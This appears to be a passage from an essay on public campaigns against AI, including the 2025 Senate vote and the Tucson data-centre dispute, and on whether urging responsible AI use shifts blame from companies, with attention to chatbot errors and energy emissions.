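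In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged state regulation of AI for years. Shortly before the vote, a senator who had negotiated a compromise abandoned it after child-safety groups and others objected. This suggests that their objections mattered, although governors and state attorneys general, who have far more influence than ordinary constituents, had also campaigned against the proposal.

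Attempts to slow the most advanced AI have been less successful. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking companies to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company announced a pause. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for the largest models, although polls commissioned by its supporters found that most Californians wanted it.

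Local opponents can sometimes stop a data centre, but the developer may build it elsewhere or change the design. In August 2025, after residents protested, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre and supplying it with water. The developer continued with the project outside the city limits, using a design that would need less water. The residents seem to have reduced the data centre's water use without preventing its construction.

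The successful campaigns mostly asked for something specific from an official or company that could grant it quickly, and some had victims who could speak for themselves. People worried about frontier AI development usually ask for much larger changes, to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?*, a Tom's Guide article, cites an August 2026 Pew survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Such general unease doesn't help campaigners much, because legislators can't tell from it which bill people want or whether the issue would affect their votes.

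### Does talk of responsible use shift the blame?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that focusing on users protects companies and governments. They cite the note under ChatGPT's answers that tells people to check important information. OpenAI built a system that states errors confidently, but the note leaves users to find them. Similarly, companion apps remind lonely teenagers that the chatbot isn't a person, when their makers could verify ages or change the design.

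This criticism is strongest when a company makes it hard for users to behave responsibly. A chatbot that ends each answer by suggesting another question encourages people to keep using it, so it is unfair to blame them for the electricity. But Maitra and colleagues accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases a chatbot had invented. Unlike a frightened teenager, a lawyer has the training and the professional duty to check a citation.

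They are less convincing about energy. They think that publishing the energy cost of single queries makes individuals feel responsible, as BP's carbon footprint calculator did. But the figures from Google and OpenAI are so small that they mostly reassure users. More seriously, these figures draw attention away from the total. PBS's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* cites a United Nations University estimate that data centres caused 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, about as much as Argentina.

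Maitra and colleagues also claim that talk about individuals often displaces talk about systems, because public debate has limited room for both. The climate experiments described earlier don't show that this happens often, and none of them was about AI.

People in the industry sometimes respond to criticism by pointing to users' own behaviour. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company that helps people sell their personal data to AI developers and other businesses, complained in 2026 that those who oppose data centres use AI themselves. One Reddit user replied, "I use 3 regularly and would welcome their destruction." Using AI while holding that view is no more inconsistent than taking Sunday drives while campaigning for a law against them.

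The main reply to Maitra and colleagues is that taking responsibility can give people influence they lacked. Garcia had no say in how Character.AI designed its chatbots until she took responsibility for getting the company to change them. But she also needed a court that would hear her case and politicians who would listen. Without such rights, a person who accepts responsibility may take on extra work without gaining influence.

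One way to tell the difference is to check whether a company that asks people to use AI responsibly also gives them what they need to do so. Hausfather can't choose the coding agent that uses the least energy, because Anthropic doesn't publish energy figures. Maitra and colleagues are suspicious of carbon labels because the labels place the burden on the user, but some users are organizations. If an employer bought coding agents for 10,000 engineers who used them as Hausfather does, their use would cause about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The employer could refuse to sign the contract until the supplier published its figures, which everyone else could then use too.
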